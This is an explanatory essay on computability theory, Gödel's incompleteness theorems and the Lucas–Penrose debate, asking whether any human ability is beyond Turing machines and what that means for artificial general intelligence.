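# Has any human ability been shown to be beyond Turing machines, and what follows for artificial general intelligence?

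## Turing-computability, and what a human exception to it would look like

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that works in discrete steps and has a finite program and an unlimited memory tape. The English mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936, before electronic computers existed, as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. He also proved that there are exactly stated problems that no such machine can solve, however long it runs. It has been disputed for most of the time since whether people can solve such problems, or do anything else that no Turing machine could do.

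The dispute bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, at least as well as people do them. A digital computer computes nothing that a Turing machine could not also compute, given time. So if some human ability were out of reach for Turing machines, no digital computer would match it either, and faster chips would not help. People who think AGI is possible usually reply that no such ability has come to light. Their argument goes roughly like this:

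1. No known human ability is non-computable, meaning that no Turing machine could reproduce it however much time and memory the machine had.
2. Whatever is computable can run on a physical machine that has enough time and memory.
3. So nothing in principle bars a machine from matching every human ability, and nothing in principle bars AGI.

If nobody knows of a human ability beyond Turing machines, it follows only that nobody knows of a computability barrier to artificial general intelligence. Concluding that there is no such barrier requires the stronger claim that every human ability is computable. That claim most needs evidence, and the failure to find an exception supports it only to the extent that people have looked where an exception would have shown up.

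A computation may be possible in principle and still need more memory than the universe holds. A program can also exist mathematically without anyone being able to find it. The argument above concerns only whether an ability is computable, not whether it is computable with resources that exist or whether anyone can write the program.

### Machines and programs

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition, for example, pairs 2 and 3 with 5. To apply computability theory to a human ability, we write its inputs and outputs as strings of symbols and ask whether a Turing machine could produce the right output for every input. Most abilities allow more than one right output, since a question can have many good answers. Such an ability is non-computable only if every function that gives an acceptable output for each input is non-computable.

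Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave his machine a tape divided into squares, each of them blank or bearing one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. The state and the scanned symbol together fix the next move: print or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, go into another state. His first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving every second square free for rough notes:

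| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prints 0, moves right | 2 |
| 2 | moves right | 3 |
| 3 | prints 1, moves right | 4 |
| 4 | moves right | 1 |

The table is the machine's whole program. Turing showed how to write any such table as a whole number, by coding each entry in letters and each letter as a digit. The machine above becomes a number of 47 digits, beginning 31332531. One machine can therefore take another machine's program as its input, and Turing used this to design a universal machine. It reads the description of any other Turing machine from its tape and does, step by step, what that machine would have done.

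The universal machine is the reason to believe that a machine with enough resources can compute anything computable. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite. How much this limit matters depends on the task. In 1935 the logician Paul Bernays pointed out that a number such as 67 raised to the power 257^729 has no concrete meaning for anyone who actually has to calculate (cited in Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026, *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*). A Turing machine could write this number out because its memory is unlimited, but nothing in the physical world could.

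### Most functions are non-computable

A short argument shows that there are functions no Turing machine can compute. Take the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number, and suppose we have an endless list of them, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on. Define a new function *g* by *g*(*n*) = 1 − *f*ₙ(*n*). It differs from *f*₁ on input 1, from *f*₂ on input 2, and likewise from every other function on the list, so it is not on the list. So no list can contain every such function. But programs can all be listed, because each one can be written as a whole number. There are therefore far more functions than programs, and nearly all functions are non-computable.

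Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, applies the counting argument to people. If human reasoning about functions comes down to the finite manipulation of finitely many symbols, then humans too can compute at most countably many functions, even with unlimited time and very advanced machines to help. This is true, but the count alone does not rule out an exception, because the set of functions humans can compute could still include one that is missing from the machine's set.

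The counting argument also gives no example of an uncomputable problem. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. The logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s, though textbooks often credit it to Turing. A proof by contradiction shows that no Turing machine can solve it.

Suppose a machine *H* could take any program *p* and input *x* and always stop, outputting 1 if *p* stops on *x* and 0 if *p* runs forever. We could then use *H* to build a second machine, *D*. Given a program *p*, *D* uses *H* to check whether *p* stops when its input is its own number. If *H* outputs 1, *D* loops forever. If *H* outputs 0, *D* stops. *D* is itself a program with a number, *d*. If *D* stops on input *d*, then *H* output 1, so *D* looped forever. If *D* does not stop on *d*, then *H* output 0, so *D* stopped.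 Both cases are contradictions. Since every step in building *D* from *H* is routine, *H* cannot exist.

Turing proved a closely related result, that no machine can decide whether any given machine will go on printing figures for ever. He worried that a proof by contradiction might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave one that shows where the machine fails. His imaginary machine goes through the numbers in order, tests whether each describes a machine that prints for ever, and copies down one figure of the output of each machine that passes. Eventually it reaches its own number. Its instructions then amount to working out the figure it is about to write and writing it, so it never gets any further.

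No Turing machine can use a single method to determine correctly, for every program, whether it stops, including those that never do. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, and a Turing machine can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. A person with a method that was right about every program would be a clear exception to the premise that human abilities are computable. So would a person who could work out the values of any other non-computable function, but the halting problem is the usual test.

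### Turing's human calculator

In section 9 of his paper, Turing argues that these machines capture one kind of human activity, calculating by following rules. In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to do this. Such a person follows what logicians call an effective method, which the philosopher Jack Copeland defines by four conditions in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, give the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error, be something a person could follow with only pencil and paper, and demand no insight, intuition or ingenuity of that person.

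Turing imagined a person calculating on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book, and asked what the work depends on. He thought the two-dimensional page was a convenience that a one-dimensional tape could replace. His student Robin Gandy later complained that Turing had argued this "much too briefly". Turing also limited the person to finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many, some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount. This restriction matters little, because a string of symbols can stand in for a new one, as the figures 1 and 7 do in 17.

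The person can take in no more than a fixed number of squares at one look. As Turing invited his readers to check, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The person can also shift attention only a limited distance in one step. To find "Theorem 157767733443477" in a very long paper, a reader has to compare figures one at a time, perhaps ticking them off in pencil, and that comparison is itself a series of small steps. Each step changes at most one symbol, which must be in view.

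Turing also assumed that what the person does next depends on the symbols in view and on their "state of mind" at that moment, and that only finitely many states of mind matter. He argued, as he had for symbols, that if there were infinitely many states, some would be so close together that the person would confuse them. If all these assumptions are right, a Turing machine can do the person's work, with one machine state for each state of mind.

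Turing's argument can do without states of mind, which a sceptic might say are far richer than arrangements of levers and wheels. Suppose the person stops after every step, writes a note explaining how to go on, leaves, and forgets everything. The note then replaces the state of mind, and it is only more symbols. Copeland's separate answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that however rich a state of mind may be, its effect on the calculation fits into a finite table. Each row of the table pairs some symbols in view with a simple operation. If there are finitely many states, there are finitely many tables, and a machine can store them all on its tape.

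Turing's argument therefore depends heavily on the number of states being finite, and the logician Kurt Gödel objected to that assumption. He accepted Turing's account of mechanical procedure as correct "beyond any doubt", but he thought Turing had disregarded the fact that mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so that the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. The objection seems weak against Turing's actual claim, because a person following a fixed method doesn't need to develop. It is stronger against anyone who extends the claim to people who invent methods.

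Turing showed that if his assumptions describe human calculation correctly, a Turing machine can do whatever a human calculator can. He did not think this proved anything about human calculators in the mathematician's sense, and he described all arguments of this type as "appeals to intuition". Some later authors, including the philosopher Saul Kripke, have argued that a full proof is available. Kripke treated a calculation as a special kind of logical deduction and relied on the claim that ordinary first-order logic can express every mathematical argument, which perhaps only intuition can support.

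Turing also did not think that rote work was the whole of intelligence. In a 1948 report he divided what an intelligent mind needs into "discipline", which he identified with effective procedures, and "initiative". He wrote that discipline "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He saw the task as discovering what initiative consists of in people and then trying to copy it in machines. This is a hopeful research programme, but his 1936 analysis does not guarantee its success.

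The philosopher Judson Webb argued in 1980 that the 1936 assumptions extend to everything people do. He held that a person has only finitely many internal states, can tell apart only finitely many states of the surroundings, and builds all behaviour out of finitely many basic acts. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, replies that Turing's reasons for finiteness belong to calculation, where the person must be able to tell one state from the next or lose their place. That requirement does not hold for someone catching a ball or following a conversation. The usual mathematical descriptions of physical systems, including neurons, allow a continuous infinity of states. Piccinini does not claim that the brain uses that infinity, but whether it does is a question about brains that an analysis of calculation cannot answer.

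### The Church–Turing thesis and claims that borrow its name

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by an effective method. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim a few months before Turing, using a quite different approach. The evidence for the thesis is good. Every function that people have found an effective method for has turned out to be Turing-computable. Church, Turing, Emil Post, Andrei Markov and others also tried to define an effective method exactly, and their definitions all gave the same class of functions.

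Copeland has worked to distinguish this thesis from stronger ones that go by the same name. One is the claim, which he calls the maximality thesis, that every function any machine can generate is computable by an effective method. The computer scientist Allen Newell took the agreement among the various definitions as support for something like this claim. But those definitions all describe what a person can do by rote, so their agreement is no evidence about machines whose basic operations no human clerk could perform.

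If "any machine" includes imaginary ones, the maximality thesis is false, because an accelerating Turing machine is a counterexample. It takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. To settle whether a program stops, it writes 0 on a reserved square and simulates the program, changing the 0 to 1 if the program ever stops. After two moments the square holds the right answer. A device that computes what no Turing machine can, whether real or imagined, is called a hypercomputer, and nobody has built one. If "any machine" means machines that obey the actual laws of physics, the maximality thesis becomes an empirical claim, similar to the principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

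The claim that matters most for minds is what Copeland calls the simulation thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any process that has a mathematical description or a scientific explanation. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, he collected statements by well-known philosophers who thought Turing or Church had established this claim or the maximality thesis. Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proved that his universal machine "can compute any function that any computer, with any architecture, can compute". John Searle, who rejected the idea that minds are programs, held that it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, with the right program and enough time and memory, can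 compute "any rule-governed input-output function".

Turing's results entail nearly the opposite of that last statement. The function that assigns 1 to every program that stops and 0 to every program that does not is fully rule-governed, yet no standard computer can compute it. Turing proved that his universal machine can do whatever any *Turing machine* can do. His proof does not settle whether brains fall within that limit, and Copeland regards it as open whether a finished neuroscience will need non-computable functions.

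Copeland calls the inference from the Church–Turing thesis to a computational mind the "Church–Turing fallacy". Piccinini's short note *The Church-Turing Fallacy* lists the thesis among the technical ideas that philosophers of mind abuse most. In a longer paper, he looks for a version of the inference that might work. He first considers a modest physical thesis, that all functions computed by physical *computing* mechanisms are Turing-computable. It is plausible, but it applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing mechanism, which is the question at issue. He then considers a bold thesis, that all functions generated by any physical system are Turing-computable. This would cover the brain, but random processes falsify it as stated, and it is hard to formulate for quantities that vary continuously. Even a successful version would be "a Pyrrhic victory", because it would put brains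 in the same class as the weather and so explain nothing about minds in particular.

Dennett argued more subtly that a good psychological theory must break intelligence down into parts that need no intelligence, or it explains nothing. Effective methods consist of steps that need no intelligence, so he concluded that any good psychological theory must describe something computable. Piccinini agrees that the parts must need no intelligence but denies that the conclusion follows, because the parts of a mechanism can lack intelligence without following a procedure.

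None of this shows that any human ability is non-computable, and Piccinini does not suggest that it does. He argues against the theory that computation *explains* the mind, but the argument for AGI does not need that theory. It requires only that some machine could produce what people produce. Someone can think that the brain is no more a computer than a thunderstorm is and still accept that a computer could imitate the brain. The victory that Piccinini calls Pyrrhic would therefore be enough for AGI, if anyone could achieve it. Piccinini also warns that simulations of chaotic systems soon diverge from the systems themselves, but AGI does not require predicting what a particular person will do next week. The machine only has to do what a competent person might have done.

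The premise that human abilities are computable therefore has to rest on evidence about people or about the physics of brains, not on the Church–Turing thesis.

### What a record of behaviour can settle

If a prodigy correctly said, for each of a million programs, whether it would ever stop, that would not show that the prodigy has a non-computable ability. Some Turing machine gives the same answers by looking them up in a table. A lookup table can reproduce any finite record, including all the moves, sentences and proofs that people have ever produced. How big such a table would be, and whether it could fit into the universe, are questions about physical resources. Any single yes-or-no question, however deep, is also computable in this sense, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right, even if nobody knows which.

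Ladha and colleagues show that a family of devices, with a separate device for each input length instead of one program for all lengths, can decide problems that no Turing machine can decide. Take any set of whole numbers, even an uncomputable one, and suppose the problem is to decide whether an input's length belongs to the set. For each length *n*, either a device that always accepts or one that always rejects is correct. Each device is trivial, and the difficulty is in knowing which one to use. Likewise, the difficulty with a lookup table for the prodigy's verdicts is in knowing which table to use.

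Turing had noticed something close to this in section 9, where he considered the endless, non-computable sequence of 0s and 1s that records which numbers describe machines that print for ever. As far as anyone knew, he wrote, people might be able to work out any given number of its figures, "but not by a uniform process". After enough figures, "an essentially new method" would be necessary to get more. This may be the best available picture of a human exception. People would never run out of new methods, and no single program would generate them all. Yet at no stage would anyone see a person do something that no machine could do.

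A finite record also cannot prove that an open-ended ability *is* computable. Even if a program has matched human performance on every test so far, infinitely many functions fit the same results but differ from the program on later tests, and by the counting argument most of them are non-computable. The conclusion that the program and the person will keep agreeing is an ordinary inductive inference. It may be a very good one, but it depends on assumptions about people that the record does not contain.

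Some of the prodigy's answers would also be hard to check. Anyone with enough time can confirm a verdict of "it stops" by running the program, but confirming "it never stops" requires a proof. Suppose the examiners accept only proofs in one fixed formal system, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. Then a Turing machine that works through every possible proof in order will eventually reach every verdict they certify. Turing described a machine of this sort in 1936. To certify a verdict that this machine misses, the examiners would have to use methods outside their system and explain why those methods deserve trust.

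So a claimed exception needs a theory as well as a performance, and the theory could be of the ability or of its physical basis. A theory of the ability would need an account of which function people compute when they exercise it, a proof that this function is not Turing-computable, and some reason to believe that people would keep getting it right beyond the cases anyone has seen. A theory of the physical basis would have to identify a process in the brain that no Turing machine can simulate and show how thought uses it. A theory that the ability *is* computable would have to meet the same standard.

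### Why randomness is not an exception

Coin tossing seems to be one candidate for such an exception. If a person tossed a fair coin forever and wrote down the results, the sequence would be non-computable with probability 1, because so few sequences are computable. Apparently, then, a person with a coin can do something no Turing machine can, and a person without a coin can do it too if brains contain truly random events.

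In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, including Claude Shannon, asked what a machine gains from a supply of random digits. Their machine prints symbols as it receives an endless string of 0s and 1s, in which each digit is a 1 with probability *p*, independently of the others. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, sets out their two definitions of what it means for such a machine to produce a set of symbols. Under the strict definition, the machine prints exactly that set with a probability above zero. Under the looser one, the set consists of the symbols that the machine will each eventually print with a probability above one half. The same sets can be produced under both definitions. If *p* is a computable number, such as ½, an ordinary deterministic machine can produce any set that the random machine can.

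For the looser sense, this is because a deterministic machine can go through all possible strings of ten random digits, then all those of eleven, and so on. For each length, it adds up the probabilities of the strings on which the random machine would have printed a given symbol. If the random machine has a more than one-half chance of ever printing that symbol, the total passes one half at some finite length, and the deterministic machine can then print the symbol.

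The theorem is about particular sets that a machine can produce with some definite reliability. This answers the objection Phillips ends with, that the result seems to be nonsense because a fair coin almost certainly yields a non-computable sequence. A machine that only copies out its coin tosses produces a different sequence on each run, and its chance of producing any sequence named in advance is zero, so it can't be used to answer a question. A coin is unpredictable in a way that a Turing machine isn't, but nobody would count that as an obstacle to AGI, because the machine can be given a coin.

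If *p* is itself a non-computable number, a random machine can produce sets that no deterministic machine can, because the long-run proportion of 1s gradually reveals the digits of *p*. Almost all numbers are non-computable, so the bias of a real coin or synapse may be too. But this offers little in practice. The original paper's example estimates the *s*-th binary digit of *p* from the first 100^*s* tosses, so the tenth digit takes 10²⁰ tosses. At a billion tosses a second, that would take more than three thousand years, and the bias would have to stay perfectly steady throughout. The result would be one more digit of an arbitrary number, which would be useful only if the digits happened to encode the answers to some worthwhile problem, such as which programs stop.

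### Actual people and idealised ones

An actual person lives for a limited time and answers a limited number of questions. Suppose a person can also distinguish only finitely many inputs in a lifetime, which is a claim about physics, not logic. A finite table could then list how that person would respond to every possible course of events. Any finite table is trivially computable, so on that supposition no actual person could have a non-computable ability.

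Appealing to human mortality makes the premise about human abilities look much safer than it is, because the same reasoning would show that nobody can add, since no one can add two numbers of 10³⁰ digits. When we say a child can add, we mean roughly that the child has a method that would give the right answer for any two numbers, given enough time, paper and patience. We nearly always idealise abilities in this way, and we do the same with computers, since a laptop with finite memory is not strictly a Turing machine either. A defender of the premise who points to human mortality but allows the machine an endless tape is holding humans and machines to different standards.

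A serious claim of an exception is therefore about an idealised person, usually a mathematician without limits of time, memory or attention. The claim must also specify how this mathematician works. If the method is fixed, with finitely many states of mind and unlimited paper, Turing's analysis applies and the result is a Turing machine, but a mathematician who keeps developing forever, as Gödel had in mind, may not be one. The claim must also specify whether the idealised mathematician makes mistakes. Actual mathematicians do, so anyone who leaves mistakes out must explain why they are incidental to the ability and not part of it. The historical record is consistent with all of these pictures.

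Even if the developing picture is right and the idealised mathematician can do something no Turing machine can, it would not follow that AGI is impossible, because AGI only has to match real people, who have limited time and space for notes. The exception would matter in practice if its source also gave real people a shortcut to answers, letting them reach within a lifetime what a computer could find only by a search too long to finish. That would be a claim about resources, and anyone making it would have to identify the shortcut.

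## 1939 to 1979: Gödel's theorem used to argue that minds are not machines

Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 are the starting point for the best-known argument that an idealised mathematician can do something no Turing machine can. Both are about formal systems, in which a machine can check every proof. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves nothing false.

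Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system able to do a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second states that no such system can prove its own consistency. The first theorem concerns proof within one particular system, and any statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, people often misread the first theorem as showing that some truths are beyond proof altogether.

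Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Because checking a proof is mechanical, the claim that a formula has a proof then becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. He constructed a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *G* has no proof in the system. If the system proved *G*, it could also confirm by calculation that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that *G* is false. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove *G*, so *G* is true. (Showing that the system also cannot disprove *G* requires a slightly stronger assumption, which the logician Barkley Rosser avoided in 1936 by modifying the sentence.) Anyone can write out *G* mechanically from a description of the system.

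The second theorem follows because the system can also carry out this reasoning, and so can prove "if this system is consistent, then *G*". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

### The ladder above Peano arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for whole numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. Let Con(PA) be the arithmetical statement that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms. Nearly all mathematicians believe Con(PA), and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a principle that PA lacks. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA).

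Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a new system, PA₁, which proves both Con(PA) and PA's Gödel sentence. But PA₁ is also a formal system, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

| System | Axioms | A truth it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| PA | Peano's axioms | Con(PA) |
| PA₁ | PA and Con(PA) | Con(PA₁) |
| PA₂ | PA₁ and Con(PA₁) | Con(PA₂) |
| PA_ω | everything in PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on | Con(PA_ω) |

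The ω in the last row is the first infinite ordinal. The ordinals continue past all the finite numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. PA_ω has infinitely many extra axioms, but a short rule generates them all, so it is still a formal system and Gödel's theorems still apply.

One could instead add the denial of Con(PA) as an axiom. If PA is consistent, the resulting system is too, because PA cannot prove Con(PA), but it proves something false. So anyone who keeps adding axioms needs a reason to believe each new one. This is easy for the first few steps, because anyone who thinks the axioms of PA are true should also accept that they never lead to 0 = 1.

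### Turing's attempt to climb it

Turing wrote his doctoral thesis at Princeton on this ladder and published it in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He asked whether every problem in a broad class of questions about numbers is solved at some step. He proved this for a simpler class, statements that every whole number passes a certain mechanical test. One example is Fermat's last theorem, that no two positive cubes add up to a cube and the same holds for every higher power. Turing showed that every true statement of this type has a proof at step ω + 1, just above the first infinite step, but he remarked that the result was "of no value".

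His reason lies in how one names an infinite step. A name is in effect a program that lists the steps below it. Turing's program tests the cases of Fermat's last theorem one by one. If every case holds, it lists steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so names ω. If a case fails, it instead lists a step defined as the one after itself. No such step exists, and a system attached to it would have its own correctness among its axioms, which by Gödel's reasoning makes it inconsistent. The next system up has an axiom that the system below is correct. In it we can prove Fermat's last theorem, because a failed case would have made the lower system inconsistent. But nobody has grounds to trust this proof without knowing that the program names a genuine step, which it does only if the theorem is true. Turing wrote that the truth of the theorem "would really be assumed". Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing’s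 Centenary*, calls the results of the thesis equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing.

Turing used the ladder to separate two faculties in mathematical reasoning. Intuition consists in making "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity supports intuition by arranging propositions, figures or drawings so that each intuitive step is hard to doubt. In a formal system, rules replace most uses of intuition, and ingenuity consists in choosing which rule to apply next. Ingenuity is dispensable in principle, because a machine can list all the proofs in order until it reaches the right one, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Turing concluded from Gödel's theorem that no formal system can remove the need for intuition. On his ladder, intuition is needed to recognise that a name refers to a genuine step.

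Intuition in Turing's sense is whatever a mathematician relies on when the rules of the current system are not enough. He described intuitive judgments as often correct "but by no means invariably", and he did not say that intuition is non-computable. A machine running a different program might supply it, and so might an unreliable guesser.

The same paper introduced oracle machines. Turing imagined giving an ordinary machine "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems", which he called an oracle. He specified only that it "cannot be a machine". When the machine enters a certain state, the oracle answers the question then written on the tape. Calculemus' *Alan Turing* mentions an interpretation on which the oracle corresponds to the intuition that recognises a Gödel sentence as true. This interpretation seems to me hard to defend on Turing's own terms, because an oracle is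 always right and intuition, as he describes it, is not.

Turing used oracle machines for a mathematical purpose. He applied his 1936 argument to them and showed that no oracle machine can decide which oracle machines go on printing forever. So even a mind with an oracle would be unable to answer some questions of this kind.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing returned to Gödel's theorem after he had begun to argue that machines could think. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Alan M. Turing*). He added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if it is not expected to be infallible.

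Gödel's theorems limit what a consistent system can prove. A machine that makes well-supported guesses as well as proofs can guess that the Gödel sentence of its proof system is true. Mathematicians do much the same when they say arithmetic is consistent.

The claim that no machine can correctly judge whether every program stops is false if the machine may change its answers. For each program, such a machine can first answer "never stops", then run the program and switch its answer if the program stops. It gives at most two answers about any program, and the last one is always right. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because an onlooker can't always tell whether the current answer is the last.

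In his 1950 paper in the journal *Mind*, Turing called the appeal to Gödel "the mathematical objection". He accepted that any particular machine will fail on some question, but replied that people often answer questions wrongly too. He added that a person who exposes one machine's failure has outdone only that machine, and that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Turing had shown that the theorem does not make people superior to machines, but not that machines can match people.

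### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion from his theorems than most people who have cited them. In *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, a lecture he gave at Brown University on 26 December 1951, he argued that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". He allowed that both might be true. A diophantine problem is a question about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, and it is absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind could devise, in any system, would settle it.

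If everything the idealised mathematician can prove about numbers is true, and some machine could list it all, then the list amounts to a consistent formal system, with a Gödel sentence that is true but not on the list. The mathematician can't prove that sentence, and can't disprove it either, because it is true. Gödel knew how to turn such sentences into diophantine problems. So if the mind is a machine, some diophantine problem is absolutely unsolvable.

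Stern (2018) emphasises in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* that this is a conditional, and it leaves both possibilities open. To conclude from it that the mind surpasses machines, one would have to show separately that there are no absolutely unsolvable problems, which nobody has done.

Gödel favoured the first half. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, traces this view from a 1939 claim that machines can never replace mathematicians to a 1972 note. In the note, Gödel explored whether people might have an effective but non-mechanical way of stating ever stronger axioms of infinity, which assert that ever larger infinite sets exist. Kossak writes that Gödel believed both halves, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's report in *Hypercomputation* that Gödel did not regard his theorem as a limit on human reasoning. In conversations recorded by the logician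 Hao Wang, Gödel shared David Hilbert's conviction that people can answer, by reasoning, every question about numbers that they can clearly pose, though he did not present this as a theorem.

Gödel presented the disjunction as a mathematically established fact, but Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, denies that it is one. Gödel's reasoning needs a definite collection of everything that people can demonstrate, and Avron doubts that there is one. Standards of proof have changed, since nearly all mathematicians from the Greeks to Gauss rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a finished whole, and most now accept them. Avron also notes that the same reasoning works for other collections, such as all the statements that *some* sound formal system can prove. Every arithmetical truth belongs to that collection, because a system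 can take it as an axiom. No single machine can therefore list the collection, but for each statement in it there is a machine that proves it. If human mathematics surpassed every finite machine only in this way, each individual achievement would still be within some machine's reach.

### Lucas's argument, step by step

Others were less cautious than Gödel. Nagel and Newman, in *Concluding Reflections*, the last chapter of their popular book on Gödel's proof, argued that calculating machines with fixed instructions cannot answer innumerable problems in elementary number theory, however ingenious their mechanisms. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas then turned the thought into a full argument. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts. His argument runs as follows:

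1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, because people can.
3. If the machine is consistent, its system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
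5. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind, even if it outdoes people at nearly everything else.

Looking back, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, conceded that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. He had preferred Gödel's because it gave him "something more" by bringing in truth as well as what a machine can or can't output.

Nobody disputes the second step, but the first is less secure than it looks. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method still applies to it. But the theorem applies to a list of statements that a machine can write out, and the statements that a self-correcting machine finally keeps need not form such a list. For example, if some machine could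 write out all the final verdicts of "never stops" from the machine that guesses whether programs stop, combining it with a machine that simply runs programs would solve the halting problem. So the first step holds for machines that never retract a statement, but people do retract statements.

The third step depends on consistency. Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". Every statement is provable in an inconsistent formal system, whereas people are selective and withdraw a claim when someone shows them that it contradicts another. This is a fair description of people, but also of Rogers's machine, so the more Lucas relied on self-correction to defend human consistency, the less his first step applied.

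Lucas also considered an inconsistent machine with a stopping rule, such as one that rejects whichever of two contradictory statements has the longer proof. He called this arbitrary and irrational. It may be, but whether people reason irrationally in some such way is a question for psychology, and if they do, a machine could match them.

### What we know about a Gödel sentence

Putnam made the most influential objection in his essay *Minds and Machines* (1960), before Lucas's paper had appeared in print. Gödel's method lets a person prove only that if a given machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this too. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and there may be no way to find that out for a complicated machine.

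Suppose that in 1961 someone had offered Lucas a machine whose axioms were those of Peano arithmetic plus Fermat's last theorem. If the theorem were false, Peano arithmetic could confirm a counterexample by calculation, and the machine would be inconsistent. So anyone who knew that the machine was consistent could conclude that the theorem was true. No one knew that until Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994. Until then, Lucas could not have known that the machine's Gödel sentence was true, even though it was.

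Other machines of this sort are easy to make by adding to PA the axiom that a certain program never stops. If PA is sound, the same reasoning shows that the resulting system is consistent exactly when the program never stops. A person who could judge the consistency of every formal system could therefore solve the halting problem. Stern calls the assumption that the mind can establish the consistency of any sound system "arguably too strong", even for an idealised mind. A more serious problem is that it grants the mathematician a non-computable ability at the outset, which is what the argument is meant to prove.

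Lucas knew that the proof's conclusion depends on assuming consistency. He argued that a mind may properly assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because thought would be impossible without assuming it and we can resolve to remove any contradiction we find. But he admitted that informal set theory had seemed as natural as arithmetic and had turned out to be inconsistent. Resolving to remove contradictions is a good policy, but it isn't evidence that none remain. Even if Lucas knew that he was consistent, he would still need to know that the machine in question was consistent too.

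### A challenge to each machine in turn

To close this last gap, Lucas compared the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who thinks that minds are machines, moves first by producing a definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then looks for something that he can do and it can't. The mechanist may revise the model as often as they like, and Lucas may examine each revision. This was also his answer to Turing's remark about petty triumphs. He didn't need to beat all machines at once, because a model of the mind has to be one particular machine, and he claimed he could beat whichever one the mechanist chose.

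In the game, the mechanist's claim that Lucas is machine *M* seems to supply the missing premise. If the claim is true and Lucas is consistent, then *M* is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas can then assert the sentence but *M* can't, so Lucas is not *M*.

But Lucas has only supposed, for the sake of argument, that he is *M*. He has shown that the sentence is true if he is *M* and is consistent, and *M* can show that too. To assert the sentence without the "if", he would have to *know* that he is *M*. The contradiction therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Lucas wanted, that a consistent machine cannot know both which machine it is and that it is consistent.

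The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that, for all Gödel proved, we may be machines whose program we cannot identify. Without the program, nobody can write down the Gödel sentence that Lucas's argument needs. This possibility isn't far-fetched, since no one designed the brain from a written specification, and its program, if it has one, might be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Lucas could object that a mechanist who won't name a machine is avoiding his challenge, but failing to name the machine doesn't show that there isn't one.

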